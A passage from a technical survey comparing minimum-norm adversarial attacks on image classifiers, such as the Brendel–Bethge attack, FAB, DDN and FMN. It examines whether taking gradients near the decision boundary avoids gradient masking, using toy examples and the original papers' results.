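| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Neural level sets is the defence on which Croce and Hein had found almost no gradient. Changing PGD's loss cut the defence's apparent robust accuracy by 39 points, to nearly the level measured with AutoAttack. PGD started near the clean image with either loss, so proximity to the decision boundary can't explain the difference.

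Before each step, Yu and colleagues' rescaled loss divides all the scores by the gap between the top two, then multiplies them by a factor that makes the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, the best factor is about 1.28. Cross-entropy then behaves as if the margin were always 1.28, however confident the classifier is, so PGD gets the numerical benefit of being near the boundary without moving the input there.

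These results greatly weaken the argument that saturation is a reason to take gradients near the boundary. They don't fully settle the question, because the margin loss did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy on two of the four defences. On MMA training, AutoAttack found robust accuracy 7 points lower than the best single loss did. The extra steps, the additional attacks or their starting points could explain that gap.

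Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling of the scores could, in principle, also mask the gradient of the margin loss. Being on the boundary wouldn't help, because the rescaling shrinks the gradient everywhere. If a network's gradient has length 1, dividing its scores by ten million changes no labels but makes the gradient short enough for Brendel's code to end the run.

The case for using gradients near the boundary is stronger when the margin itself goes flat away from it. Consider a classifier for one-pixel images with the margin $\tanh(50(x-0.5))$. The example is artificial, but Brendel and colleagues describe a real network whose training pushes its internal units into saturation in a similar way. At a clean image of 0.8, the margin's slope is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, which may well be computed as zero in single precision. On the boundary, at 0.5, the slope is 50. Using a margin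 loss doesn't help at 0.8 because the flatness comes from the margin rather than the softmax. An attack that reaches the boundary by binary search would find a usable slope there.

An attack can also get trapped on the way from the clean image to the boundary. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives a toy case with one input. The margin's gradient is the difference between two terms, one for each class, and the term for the correct class dominates. From the clean input at 0, following the margin loss takes the attack to +2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that starts among misclassified inputs and stays on the boundary avoids this trap. The paper instead proposes Margin Decomposition, which changes the loss again by working on the two terms separately.

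### Accurate gradients that mislead

Is closeness to the boundary enough on its own? The following counterexample is constructed for illustration and doesn't come from a trained network. A classifier for one-pixel images has the margin

$$g(x) = x - 0.5 + 0.001\,\sin(10000x)$$

The sine term is at most 0.001 in magnitude, so every boundary point lies within 0.001 of 0.5. The slope is $1 + 10\cos(10000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. Although the margin rises with $x$ overall, the slope is negative wherever the cosine is below −0.1, which is at about 47% of points, both near the boundary and elsewhere. The margin crosses zero seven times, and the slope has the wrong sign at three of those crossings.

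From a clean image of 0.8, an attack that follows the slope in short steps stops in the first dip. The Brendel–Bethge attack would do much better. If it starts from a misclassified image at 0.1, ten steps of binary search bring it to within about 0.002 of 0.5, nearly as close to the clean image as a misclassified input can be. However, this success comes from the starting point and the binary search, before the attack computes any gradients.

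This advantage disappears with a second pixel. Let the margin be $x_2 - 0.5 + 0.001\sin(10000x_1)$. The boundary is a rippled line that stays within 0.001 of the straight line $x_2 = 0.5$, but over 94% of the range of $x_1$ its normal is more than 45 degrees away from the straight line's normal, which points along the second pixel. Suppose the clean image is (0.2, 0.9) and the binary search ends near (0.8, 0.5). The closest adversarial examples are about 0.4 from the clean image, but every ripple on the way to them contains a local minimum of the distance to the clean image. An attack with very short steps would stop at the first one, about 0.72 from the clean image.

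Momentum could smooth out the ripples and recover the general direction, in this attack or in PGD.

This margin is smooth, so it meets the only assumption Brendel and colleagues state about the boundary. It also satisfies Chen and colleagues' smoothness condition, with $L$ equal to 100,000. Their bound still holds, but it is informative only when $\delta$ is much smaller than a ripple.

Gradients can even be worst at the boundary. For example, the margin $(x-0.5)^3$ has a slope of 0.27 at $x=0.8$ but zero at the boundary, $x=0.5$. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes this case by requiring a minimum gradient length on the boundary, but a defended model may not meet that requirement.

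### Closeness and the three forms of masking

Shattered gradients can also come from numerical instability. Being close to the boundary can fix some of this, such as the softmax underflow, but not the pixel rounding in Goodfellow's example. For such operations, Athalye and colleagues propose Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which extends the trick of ignoring the rounding in the backward pass by replacing the operation there with a smooth approximation. The forward pass has to keep the original operation. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack was much less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. An attack can use this method at the clean image or on the boundary.

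Stochastic gradients may be a bigger problem near the boundary. The margin there is close to zero, so a little randomness can change the label from one run to the next. A wrong label makes the binary search discard the half of the interval that contains the crossing. If each of ten checks had a 10% chance of a wrong label, all ten labels would be right only about 35% of the time.

*PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to classifiers of this kind. The original attack narrows its binary search to $d^{-3/2}$ of the distance to the clean image, about six millionths for a CIFAR-10 picture. That precision has little meaning if the boundary moves further than this between runs. When gradients are available, the standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation, the kind of averaging that Popovic and colleagues used. It relies on the gradient of an average being the average of the gradients,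 which is as true far from the boundary as near it.

Randomness can also hide a local minimum in the loss surface. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss of a randomised defence around an image and finds a spiky surface with many local minima. With the randomness fixed, the surface is much smoother but still has a significant local minimum. Starting the attack on the misclassified side might bypass that minimum, but it wouldn't remove the noise.

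Vanishing and exploding gradients are harder to judge, because a long computation can produce both in the same model. In another artificial example, a clean-up loop replaces a grey pixel $x$ with $3x^2 - 2x^3$ a hundred times. Values above 0.5 move towards white and values below 0.5 towards black, and a classifier then separates the two. The derivative of the whole loop is practically zero almost everywhere. At exactly 0.5, however, each round multiplies the derivative by 1.5, so after a hundred rounds it is about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

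The gradient is larger on this boundary than away from it, but the steep region is so narrow that even in double precision, the closest numbers on either side of 0.5 fall outside it. An attack that approached by binary search would almost certainly miss this region and find a gradient of zero. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching over a new variable $z$, with $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attack then only needs to differentiate through $h$ and the classifier.

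### Curvature

Even with an accurate normal, the Brendel–Bethge attack steps along a flat estimate of a curved boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary's curvature using the largest ball that touches it at each point and lies inside one of the two regions. The curvature is one divided by the smallest of these radii, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. If the boundary bends like a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.2 along the tangent ends about 0.02 off the boundary, and the normal turns by about 11 degrees. Halving the step cuts the distance from the boundary to roughly a quarter and the change in angle to roughly half.

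Curvature also connects the attack to Chen and colleagues' bound. The boundary's curvature in a given direction is the margin's second derivative in that direction divided by the length of the margin's gradient, so the ratio $L/\|\nabla S\|$ in their bound limits how sharply the boundary can bend at that point. The bound is strong where this limit keeps the boundary nearly flat, and it weakens as the limit allows sharper bends, like those in the rippled line.

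*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the decision boundary's curvature near 1,000 validation images for two trained CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved, one way or the other, in the rest. This flatness isn't inevitable. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) found that in networks with random weights, the boundary's curvature in some directions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

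A minimum-norm attack can't use only the flat directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 the boundary curved more between a test image and a nearby adversarial example than between two test images. It also curved more in the directions in which it came closest to the image than in random directions. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from another image and ends near an adversarial example, so its flat approximation of the boundary probably gets less accurate as the attack proceeds, which is a good reason to take shorter steps towards the end.

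Some measurements are more encouraging for the attack. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is close to an image in many directions. At an L2 distance of 0.25, changes in the closest direction they found cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 2%. Changes in the tenth direction, at right angles to the first nine, still cut it to 10%. If adversarial examples are this common around an image, an attack that misses the closest one may still find another nearby.

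Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images. The attack approximates the boundary as flat, so it should work best on adversarially trained networks, where gradient masking seems to be least of a problem. Paiton and colleagues used networks with smooth activation functions, since measuring curvature requires second derivatives, and none of these networks had a defence designed to mask gradients. Their results don't show how sharply the boundary bends in a masked model.

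## Other gradient attacks that stay close to the boundary

If gradients are more reliable near the boundary, other attacks that work there should benefit too. Several minimum-norm attacks spend most of their steps near the boundary, but they differ from the Brendel–Bethge attack in where they start, which loss they use and how they choose each step. Comparing them can help separate the effect of staying near the boundary from the effects of these choices.

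Their common ancestor is DeepFool, which already replaced the boundary with a flat estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start at the clean image and consider each wrong class $k$ separately. Let $m_k = Z_y - Z_k$ be the correct class's lead over class $k$. If the scores were linear, the L2 distance from the current image $\tilde{x}$ to the boundary with that class would be

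$$d_k = \frac{|m_k(\tilde{x})|}{\|\nabla m_k(\tilde{x})\|_2}$$

DeepFool picks the class whose estimated boundary is closest and steps straight to it. This needn't be the class with the second-highest score. If cat trails dog by 1.8 and the gradient of that gap has length 2, the cat boundary is about 0.9 away. If wolf trails dog by 2.4 but the gradient has length 4, the wolf boundary is about 0.6 away. DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes, then multiplies the whole change by 1.02 to push the image across. On the two-pixel classifier used earlier, its first step leads from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.36, 0.52), the closest point on the boundary. On a curved boundary, the path can drift sideways because each step is computed from the current image without reference to the clean one, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that the result is the closest adversarial example. DeepFool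 also stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so it never takes a gradient on the misclassified side.

### FAB: a pull towards the clean image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, keeps DeepFool's flat estimate of the boundary but continues after it first finds an adversarial example. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents it for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. FAB starts at the clean image $x$, and at each step it chooses the class $s$ with the nearest estimated boundary. For norms other than L2, the formula for $d_k$ replaces the gradient's L2 length with the sum of its absolute entries (L-infinity) or its largest absolute entry (L1).

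FAB then projects the current image and the clean image onto the estimated boundary. Each projection is the closest point on the estimated boundary where every pixel value is valid. If a pixel reaches its limit, FAB changes other pixels more to compensate. DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when projecting and clips the values afterwards, which can leave the image short of the boundary. If no valid image lies on the estimated boundary, FAB uses the valid image closest to it.

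Let $\delta$ be the change that takes the current image to its projection, and $\delta_x$ the change that does the same for the clean image. The next image is a weighted average of the two results:

$$\tilde{x}' = \operatorname{clip}\big[(1-\alpha)(\tilde{x} + \eta\,\delta) + \alpha\,(x + \eta\,\delta_x)\big]$$

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|\delta\|_p + \|\delta_x\|_p},\; \alpha_{\max}\right\}$$

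The factor $\eta$ is slightly more than 1, so the step overshoots the estimated boundary. The weight $\alpha$ pulls the image towards the clean image's projection. FAB computes its flat estimate of the boundary at the current image, and the estimate may be poor further away. FAB therefore keeps the pull weak when the current image is already close to the boundary, and caps $\alpha$ at $\alpha_{\max}$.

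Without a trust region, a Brendel–Bethge step that aimed exactly at the estimated boundary would also end at the clean image's projection. The Brendel–Bethge attack avoids moving all the way there at once by limiting the step's length, while FAB limits the projection's weight.

If the new image is misclassified, FAB saves it if it is the closest one so far. It then moves back towards the clean image,

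$$\tilde{x}' \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,\tilde{x}'$$

with $\beta = 0.9$, which removes a tenth of the change. This often returns the image to the correctly classified side, and the next step crosses the boundary again.

Suppose FAB has reached (0.6, 0.38) on the two-pixel classifier. The margin is 0.04, so the label is still correct. The current image projects to (0.608, 0.396), the clean image projects to (0.36, 0.52), and $\alpha$ is about 0.048. With $\eta = 1.05$, the next image is (0.597, 0.403), which the classifier gets wrong, at a distance of 0.446 from the clean image. FAB saves this image and moves back toward the clean image to (0.557, 0.383), where the label is correct again. The next two crossings are at distances of 0.421 and 0.403, and the smallest possible distance is 0.358.

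For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 and $\eta$ to 1.05, with 100 steps. For Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs, they use 0.05 and 1.3. They keep the same values for all three norms, except that L1 attacks on Restricted ImageNet use 300 steps.

The overshoot usually leaves the best saved image, $x_{\text{out}}$, a little past the boundary. FAB ends with a short search along the line from there to the clean image, estimating the crossing by linear interpolation:

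$$x^* = x_{\text{out}} + \frac{|m_s(x_{\text{out}})|}{|m_s(x_{\text{out}})| + m_s(x)}\,(x - x_{\text{out}})$$

It checks the label at the estimated point, replaces whichever end of the segment has the same label with that point, and repeats, using three forward passes in total. The published formula has a sign error: its denominator adds two margins of opposite sign instead of subtracting them. On the two-pixel classifier, the published formula would move (0.368, 0.536) away from the clean image, while the corrected formula leads to the boundary at (0.36, 0.52).

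Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so a run of 100 steps takes 303 passes. The second forward pass checks whether the new image is misclassified. Further runs start from random points half as far from the clean image as the best example so far.

Counting one backward pass understates the computation, because FAB needs the gradient of every class's score to find the nearest boundary. This becomes slow with 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein offer a targeted version that projects onto the boundary with one preselected class. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest score at the clean image, and later runs target others, but any wrong label still counts as a success. AutoAttack also includes a version of FAB.

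### Why FAB might resist masking

Croce and Hein say that FAB resists gradient masking because it has no step size to tune and depends only on the gradient's direction. They also prove that FAB returns exactly the same image if a defence multiplies all the scores by the same positive number or adds the same number to all of them. As in the Brendel–Bethge attack, the estimated boundary depends only on the ratio between the margin and its gradient, which these changes don't affect. The final search uses a ratio of margins, which also stays the same, and the other steps use only distances and positions.

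The proof is sound in exact arithmetic, but the claim that only the gradient's direction matters is too strong. If a defence shrinks the gradient without shrinking the margin, FAB's estimate of the boundary moves farther away. In the earlier one-pixel example with the margin $\tanh(50(x-0.5))$, the clean image is $x = 0.8$, where the margin is almost 1 and the slope is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. FAB would estimate that the boundary is about 50 billion units away, when it is only 0.3 away. No valid image is that far away, so FAB would set the pixel to 0, the valid value closest to the estimate. The classifier gets that image wrong, so FAB would still have an adversarial example. If the computer rounded the slope to zero, the formula for $d_k$ would divide by zero.

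These reasons concern FAB's loss and step rule and don't depend on being near the boundary. Rescaling doesn't affect DeepFool's steps either. FAB takes its first gradient at the clean image and starts its later runs closer to that image than the best adversarial example is. If FAB succeeds where PGD with cross-entropy fails, the logit margin alone could explain the result.

### Boundary Projection: reach the boundary, then move along it

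*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack called Boundary Projection. The attack first tries to get a wrong label quickly, with little concern for distance, and only then reduces the L2 distance.

The loss is cross-entropy. Let $\hat{g}$ be the gradient of $\log p_y$, the log-probability of the correct class, scaled to length one. In the first stage, the attack starts at the clean image and repeats

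$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big[\tilde{x} - 2\gamma_i\,\hat{g}\big], \qquad \gamma_i = 0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{i}{K+1}$$

until the label changes, where $i$ is the number of steps taken so far and $K$ is the total allowed. The first step is 1.4 long and later ones approach 2. This stage took an average of seven steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it took an average of three steps when the attack had 20 in total.

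In the second stage, the next step depends on the current label. If the label is wrong, the attack tries to reduce the distance to the clean image to $\varepsilon = \gamma_i\|\delta\|_2$, where $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$ is the current change. It does so while moving at a right angle to the gradient, which keeps the loss roughly constant. With $r = \delta^\top\hat{g}$, the point $v = x + r\hat{g}$ is the closest one to the clean image that such a move can reach. The attack heads straight for $v$ and stops at the target distance:

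$$\tilde{x}' = v + \sqrt{\max(\varepsilon^2 - r^2,\,0)}\;\frac{\tilde{x} - v}{\|\tilde{x} - v\|_2}$$

If even $v$ is further away than the target, the attack moves to $v$. As $\gamma_i$ rises towards 1, the target approaches the current distance and the steps get shorter.

If the label has become correct again, the attack moves straight against the gradient until its distance from the clean image is $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_2/\gamma_i$:

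$$\tilde{x}' = \tilde{x} - \Big(r + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - \|\delta\|_2^2 + r^2}\Big)\,\hat{g}$$

This doesn't guarantee a wrong label, but the attack already has an adversarial example from the first stage. Each step in either stage takes one forward and one backward pass. In the second stage, the attack rounds the image to 256 brightness levels after every step and adjusts the step's length so that rounding doesn't cancel it.

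On a linear boundary, Boundary Projection and the Brendel–Bethge attack move in the same direction. From (0.8, 0.3) on the two-pixel classifier, a Boundary Projection step with $\gamma_i = 0.7$ ends at (0.566, 0.417) before rounding. The Brendel–Bethge step, with a trust region of 0.2, stops earlier on the same line, at (0.621, 0.389).

The Brendel–Bethge step corrects the margin to zero, or slightly past it, while Boundary Projection only keeps its current loss. If the first stage ends well past the boundary, the attack follows a surface of constant loss there instead of the boundary. For example, if a step of length 0.5 took it straight across the two-pixel boundary, from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.424, 0.647), the change would be parallel to the gradient. Then $v$ would be the current image, and by the published formula the attack would stay there. It would report a distance of 0.5, although an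 adversarial example exists at 0.358. On a real network the gradient changes direction from point to point, so the attack should rarely stop like this, but a long first stage could still leave it some way from the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their loss is mostly flat where the classifier is right, and scaling the gradient to length one doesn't help if it is zero. This kind of saturation ends once the image is misclassified. The weights that cross-entropy gives to the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$. The true class would be predicted if its probability $p_y$ were above one half, so this sum is at least one half for every misclassified image, however far it is from the boundary. For an attack that uses cross-entropy, being on the wrong side of the boundary may therefore matter more than being close to it.

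### DDN and Fast Minimum-Norm: crossing the boundary repeatedly

PGD searches within a fixed distance. The attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, changes that distance after every step. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, start at the clean image with a radius $\varepsilon_0$ of 1. The radius shrinks after a success and grows after a failure:

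$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the label at step } k-1 \text{ is wrong}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if it is correct}\end{cases}$$

The attack also takes a gradient step to improve the direction of the change, then rescales the change to the new radius:

$$\delta_k = \varepsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\hat{g}}{\|\delta_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\hat{g}\|_2}$$

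Here $\hat{g}$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scaled to length one, and it points away from the correct class. The step size $\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Finally, the attack clips the pixel values and rounds them to 256 levels. Rony and colleagues choose $\gamma = 0.05$ so that 100 steps can shrink the radius from 1 to about the size of the smallest change that survives rounding, which is one pixel altered by one level.

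Suppose the direction has already settled and the boundary in that direction is 0.5 from the clean image. Ignoring clipping and rounding, the radius then develops as follows:

| Step | Radius | Label at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.998 | wrong |
| 15 | 0.512 | wrong |
| 16 | 0.486 | correct |
| 17 | 0.511 | wrong |
| 18 | 0.485 | correct |
| 33 | 0.501 | wrong |

The radius grows once because the clean image has the correct label, and then shrinks 15 times until it crosses the boundary. The label then alternates between correct and incorrect. Shrinking by 5% and growing by 5% multiplies the radius by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so each pair of steps brings the successful images slightly closer to the boundary. By step 33, the attack has found an adversarial example at a radius of 0.501.

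In this run, only the first gradient comes from the clean image. The next 14 come from the misclassified side, where cross-entropy isn't saturated, and the attack gets close to the boundary from that side. If the boundary were 2 away instead of 0.5, DDN would need 15 successive increases in the radius to reach it, and all the gradients until then would come from the correctly classified side. DDN's default radius therefore partly determines how much saturation it encounters.

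DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity with the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack. FMN treats the radius as an upper limit and leaves shorter changes alone, whereas DDN stretches them to the radius. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling makes it hard to search under the other norms, especially L0, which counts the altered pixels, and L1, which sums the sizes of the changes.

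FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin and no longer needs a starting radius. Until its first success, it estimates the distance to the boundary in the same way as DeepFool and adds it to the length of the current change:

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta_{k-1})}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta_{k-1})\|_q}$$

The subscript $q$ stands for the same measure of gradient length that FAB uses. After the first success, with $\delta^*$ as the smallest successful change so far, the rule becomes

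$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}\min\{(1-\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1},\; \|\delta^*\|_p\} & \text{if the last label is wrong}\\ (1+\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if it is correct}\end{cases}$$

Each step moves the change a distance $\alpha_k$ in the direction that lowers the margin and projects it back within the radius. Both $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ fall along half a cosine wave. For example, $\gamma_k$ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 in Pintor and colleagues' experiments and ends at 0.0001:

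$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big)$$

If the boundary is 0.5 away, DDN's radius still changes by about 0.025 per step at the end of its run, while FMN's changes by only 0.00005. If the scores were linear, FMN's first estimate of the radius would also be the correct 0.5, whereas DDN took 15 steps to get close.

FMN can start from the clean image or from an image of another class. In the second case, it begins with a ten-step binary search towards the clean image, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does. An experiment can therefore change the starting point while keeping the loss and the step rule the same, which is close to the controlled test that the claim about the boundary needs. But in their main comparison, Pintor and colleagues ran both versions and kept the better result for each image, so their figures don't show how much the starting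 point mattered. Pintor and colleagues do suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around clean images may have made FMN less effective on a few robust models. This fits Brendel's earlier idea, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't measure the gradients.

Scionis and colleagues adapted FMN's rule for the radius to turn Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, into a minimum-norm attack. When progress stalls, their version can halve the step size and continue from the best adversarial example so far, which returns the search to the misclassified side of the boundary. They chose from a 2026 pool of attacks that includes DDN and FMN but not FAB or the Brendel–Bethge attack.

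### Following and crossing

Pintor and colleagues classify FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack as boundary attacks, and DDN and FMN as projected-gradient attacks. These categories describe how the attacks calculate their steps better than where they take their gradients. FAB's backward step regularly returns it to the correctly classified side, and DDN stays within about 5% of the boundary distance once its direction has settled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack also alternates between the two sides, although it is designed to stay mostly on the misclassified one. They also point out that all the attacks they compare work around the boundary when minimising distance, even PGD when it is combined with a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

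A useful comparison between two attacks has to change as little as possible besides the property being tested. Boundary Projection and DDN both start at the clean image and use cross-entropy, so a difference in their results could come from following the boundary instead of crossing it, though their step lengths also differ. FMN with a misclassified start is the closest match for the Brendel–Bethge attack. Both use the same loss and the same kind of binary search, but FMN crosses the boundary where the Brendel–Bethge attack tries to follow it. Comparing FAB with the Brendel–Bethge attack is a weaker test of the starting point because their step rules also differ.

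| Attack | Starting point | Loss | Path | Main settings | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Clean image | Score difference to the nearest class | Stops at the first crossing | Final overshoot | 1 forward, plus gradients for all classes |
| FAB | Clean image, then random points near it | Score difference to the nearest or a preselected class | Crosses repeatedly, with a pull towards the clean image | $\alpha_{\max}$, $\eta$, $\beta$ | 2 forward, 1 backward (more work with many classes) |
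| Boundary Projection | Clean image | Cross-entropy | Moves along a surface of constant loss, with some crossings | First-stage step length, lowest $\gamma_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DDN | Clean image | Cross-entropy | Crosses repeatedly | Starting radius, $\gamma$, step size | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| FMN | Clean or misclassified image | Logit margin | Crosses repeatedly, in shrinking swings | First and last values of $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
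| Brendel–Bethge | Misclassified image | Logit margin | Follows the boundary | Trust region; also overshoot and momentum in the code | 1 forward, 1 backward |

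## The attack designers' own comparisons

The papers that introduced these attacks compare each new attack with rivals, but none includes an experiment that varies only the distance from the boundary. Comparisons with rivals that share the new attack's loss or starting point are more useful than the overall rankings for judging the claim that these attacks avoid gradient masking.

### The 2019 experiment

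Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with seven others on six networks. Of the three that classify MNIST digits, one was defended with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one with defensive distillation, and one with Kolter and Wong's provable defence, which trains the network against a mathematical overestimate of the worst possible attack. The fourth network is an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The fifth classifies reduced ImageNet photographs and uses logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The sixth is a ResNet-50 with no defence.

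The experiment used 1,000 images per network, untargeted and targeted attacks, and all four norms. The researchers tried between one and 96 settings for each of the other attacks, with the most for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and repeated every run five times. They seem to have tried only eight settings for their own attack, so the tuning probably favoured the others.

For L0, L1 and L2, the attack designers report the median distance of the adversarial examples. For L-infinity, they report accuracy at a single distance, because PGD needs the distance to be set in advance. They chose this distance separately for each network so that the strongest attack would leave an accuracy of roughly 50%, where differences between attacks are easy to see. In the untargeted tests, the strongest attack left accuracies between 31% and 70%.

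The untargeted results for L-infinity and L2 are below. Lower is better in every column. After peer review, the conference asked Brendel and colleagues to include the version of PGD that uses Adam, an update rule that adapts the step size for each pixel.

| Network | L-infinity accuracy: PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge | Median L2 distance: Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
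| MNIST, adversarial training | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distillation | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, no defence | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

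### Where the gains came from

The Brendel–Bethge attack has the best figure in every row, tied with DDN on the distilled network. But its largest gain over PGD, 14 points, came on the one network without a defence. If it did better mainly because it avoids masked gradients, we'd expect it to gain least on an undefended network.

On the network defended by distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken, the gain over PGD was 0.9 points. With a gap that small, masking can't have hindered PGD much in this experiment, so the result can't show which attack works better against masking.

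Some of the gaps also look larger in accuracy than in distance. On what appears to be the same adversarially trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein found that accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts fell from 64.7% at an L-infinity distance of 0.325 to 13.8% at 0.35, or about two points for every 0.001 of distance. If accuracy falls at a roughly even rate over that range, the Brendel–Bethge attack's 11-point lead over PGD on this network corresponds to only about 0.005 of distance. The distances on the ImageNet networks were tiny. On ResNet-50 the limit was 0.0006, about 0.15 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

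The L2 results are more informative because the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the same margin loss as the Brendel–Bethge attack but starts near the clean image. On the two ImageNet networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack nearly matches the Brendel–Bethge attack, while DDN, which uses cross-entropy, is clearly worse. The loss could therefore explain most of the Brendel–Bethge attack's lead on those networks. It might also explain much of the L-infinity lead over PGD, both versions of which used cross-entropy.

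A later experiment by Pintor and colleagues also suggests that an attack can beat PGD on undefended photograph classifiers without starting from a misclassified image. They ran FMN, which moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts, only from clean images, and gave both attacks 1,000 queries. At an L-infinity distance of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0% against a ResNet-18, while both succeeded on 49.0% against VGG16. Under L1 and L2, FMN did better on both networks, by 4 to 9 percentage points.

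On the adversarially trained MNIST network, by contrast, the Carlini–Wagner attack does worst despite having the right loss. DDN starts at the clean image and follows cross-entropy, yet it achieves almost four-fifths of the improvement from 3.24 to 1.15. DDN spends most of its steps near the boundary, which fits the idea that gradients are better there. But unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, DDN also scales every gradient to length one, and that alone would help on a network whose gradients vary greatly in size.

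The step rule also mattered under L-infinity. On this MNIST network, switching PGD to Adam while keeping the same loss and the same kind of start recovered 6.7 of the 11 points. On ResNet-50, switching to Adam recovered less than one of the 14 points.

The targeted tests gave similar results, with median L2 distances of 4.79, 2.22 and 1.70 for the three attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network. The new Brendel–Bethge attack trailed only on logit pairing under L-infinity, where it left 0.9% accuracy and PGD with Adam left 0.6%. That is a difference of three images in 1,000, and both attacks left the network with almost no accuracy at this distance.

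The largest relative gains came under L0 and L1, where the competing attacks were weak. One of them, SparseFool, failed on many images. The best competing L1 attack was EAD, a relative of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, EAD's median distance was about five times that of the Brendel–Bethge attack.

### Speed, and what the sensitivity test leaves open

Brendel and colleagues report that their L2 attack generally needed 10 to 20 queries to get close to its final distance, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often needed several hundred steps. Under L-infinity, the new attack generally overtook PGD after about 10 queries. They picked the best setting for each network at every number of queries, so a user with one fixed setting should expect slower progress.

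A budget of 20 queries may also allow only about five steps along the boundary, because the binary search can use 10 queries and each step takes two. Much of the early progress must then come from the starting image, the binary search and a few long steps.

Pintor and colleagues, who include Wieland Brendel, broadly confirmed the Brendel–Bethge attack's speed. They counted the queries each attack needed to get within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. For untargeted L2 attacks, the Brendel–Bethge attack needed 20 to 24 queries on six of seven networks and 337 on the seventh. Under L1 it needed 24 to 674. This measure compares an attack only with its own later result, so an attack that gets stuck early can look fast.

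The 2019 paper adds that solving the step problem has little effect on running time. Pintor and colleagues found this to be roughly true for untargeted L2 attacks, but not for other norms. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a query by the 2019 paper's attack took 27 milliseconds under L2 and 61 under L-infinity. Under both norms, FMN took 25 milliseconds and FAB took about 84.

Brendel and colleagues varied only their attack's settings and the number of repetitions. They compared against the best result from eight settings and five repetitions, with 1,000 steps in each run. Using one setting instead of eight made the results 4% worse. Using one setting and one repetition made them 15% to 19% worse. Results for PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack worsened by about as much, so all three attacks benefited more from extra repetitions than from extra settings.

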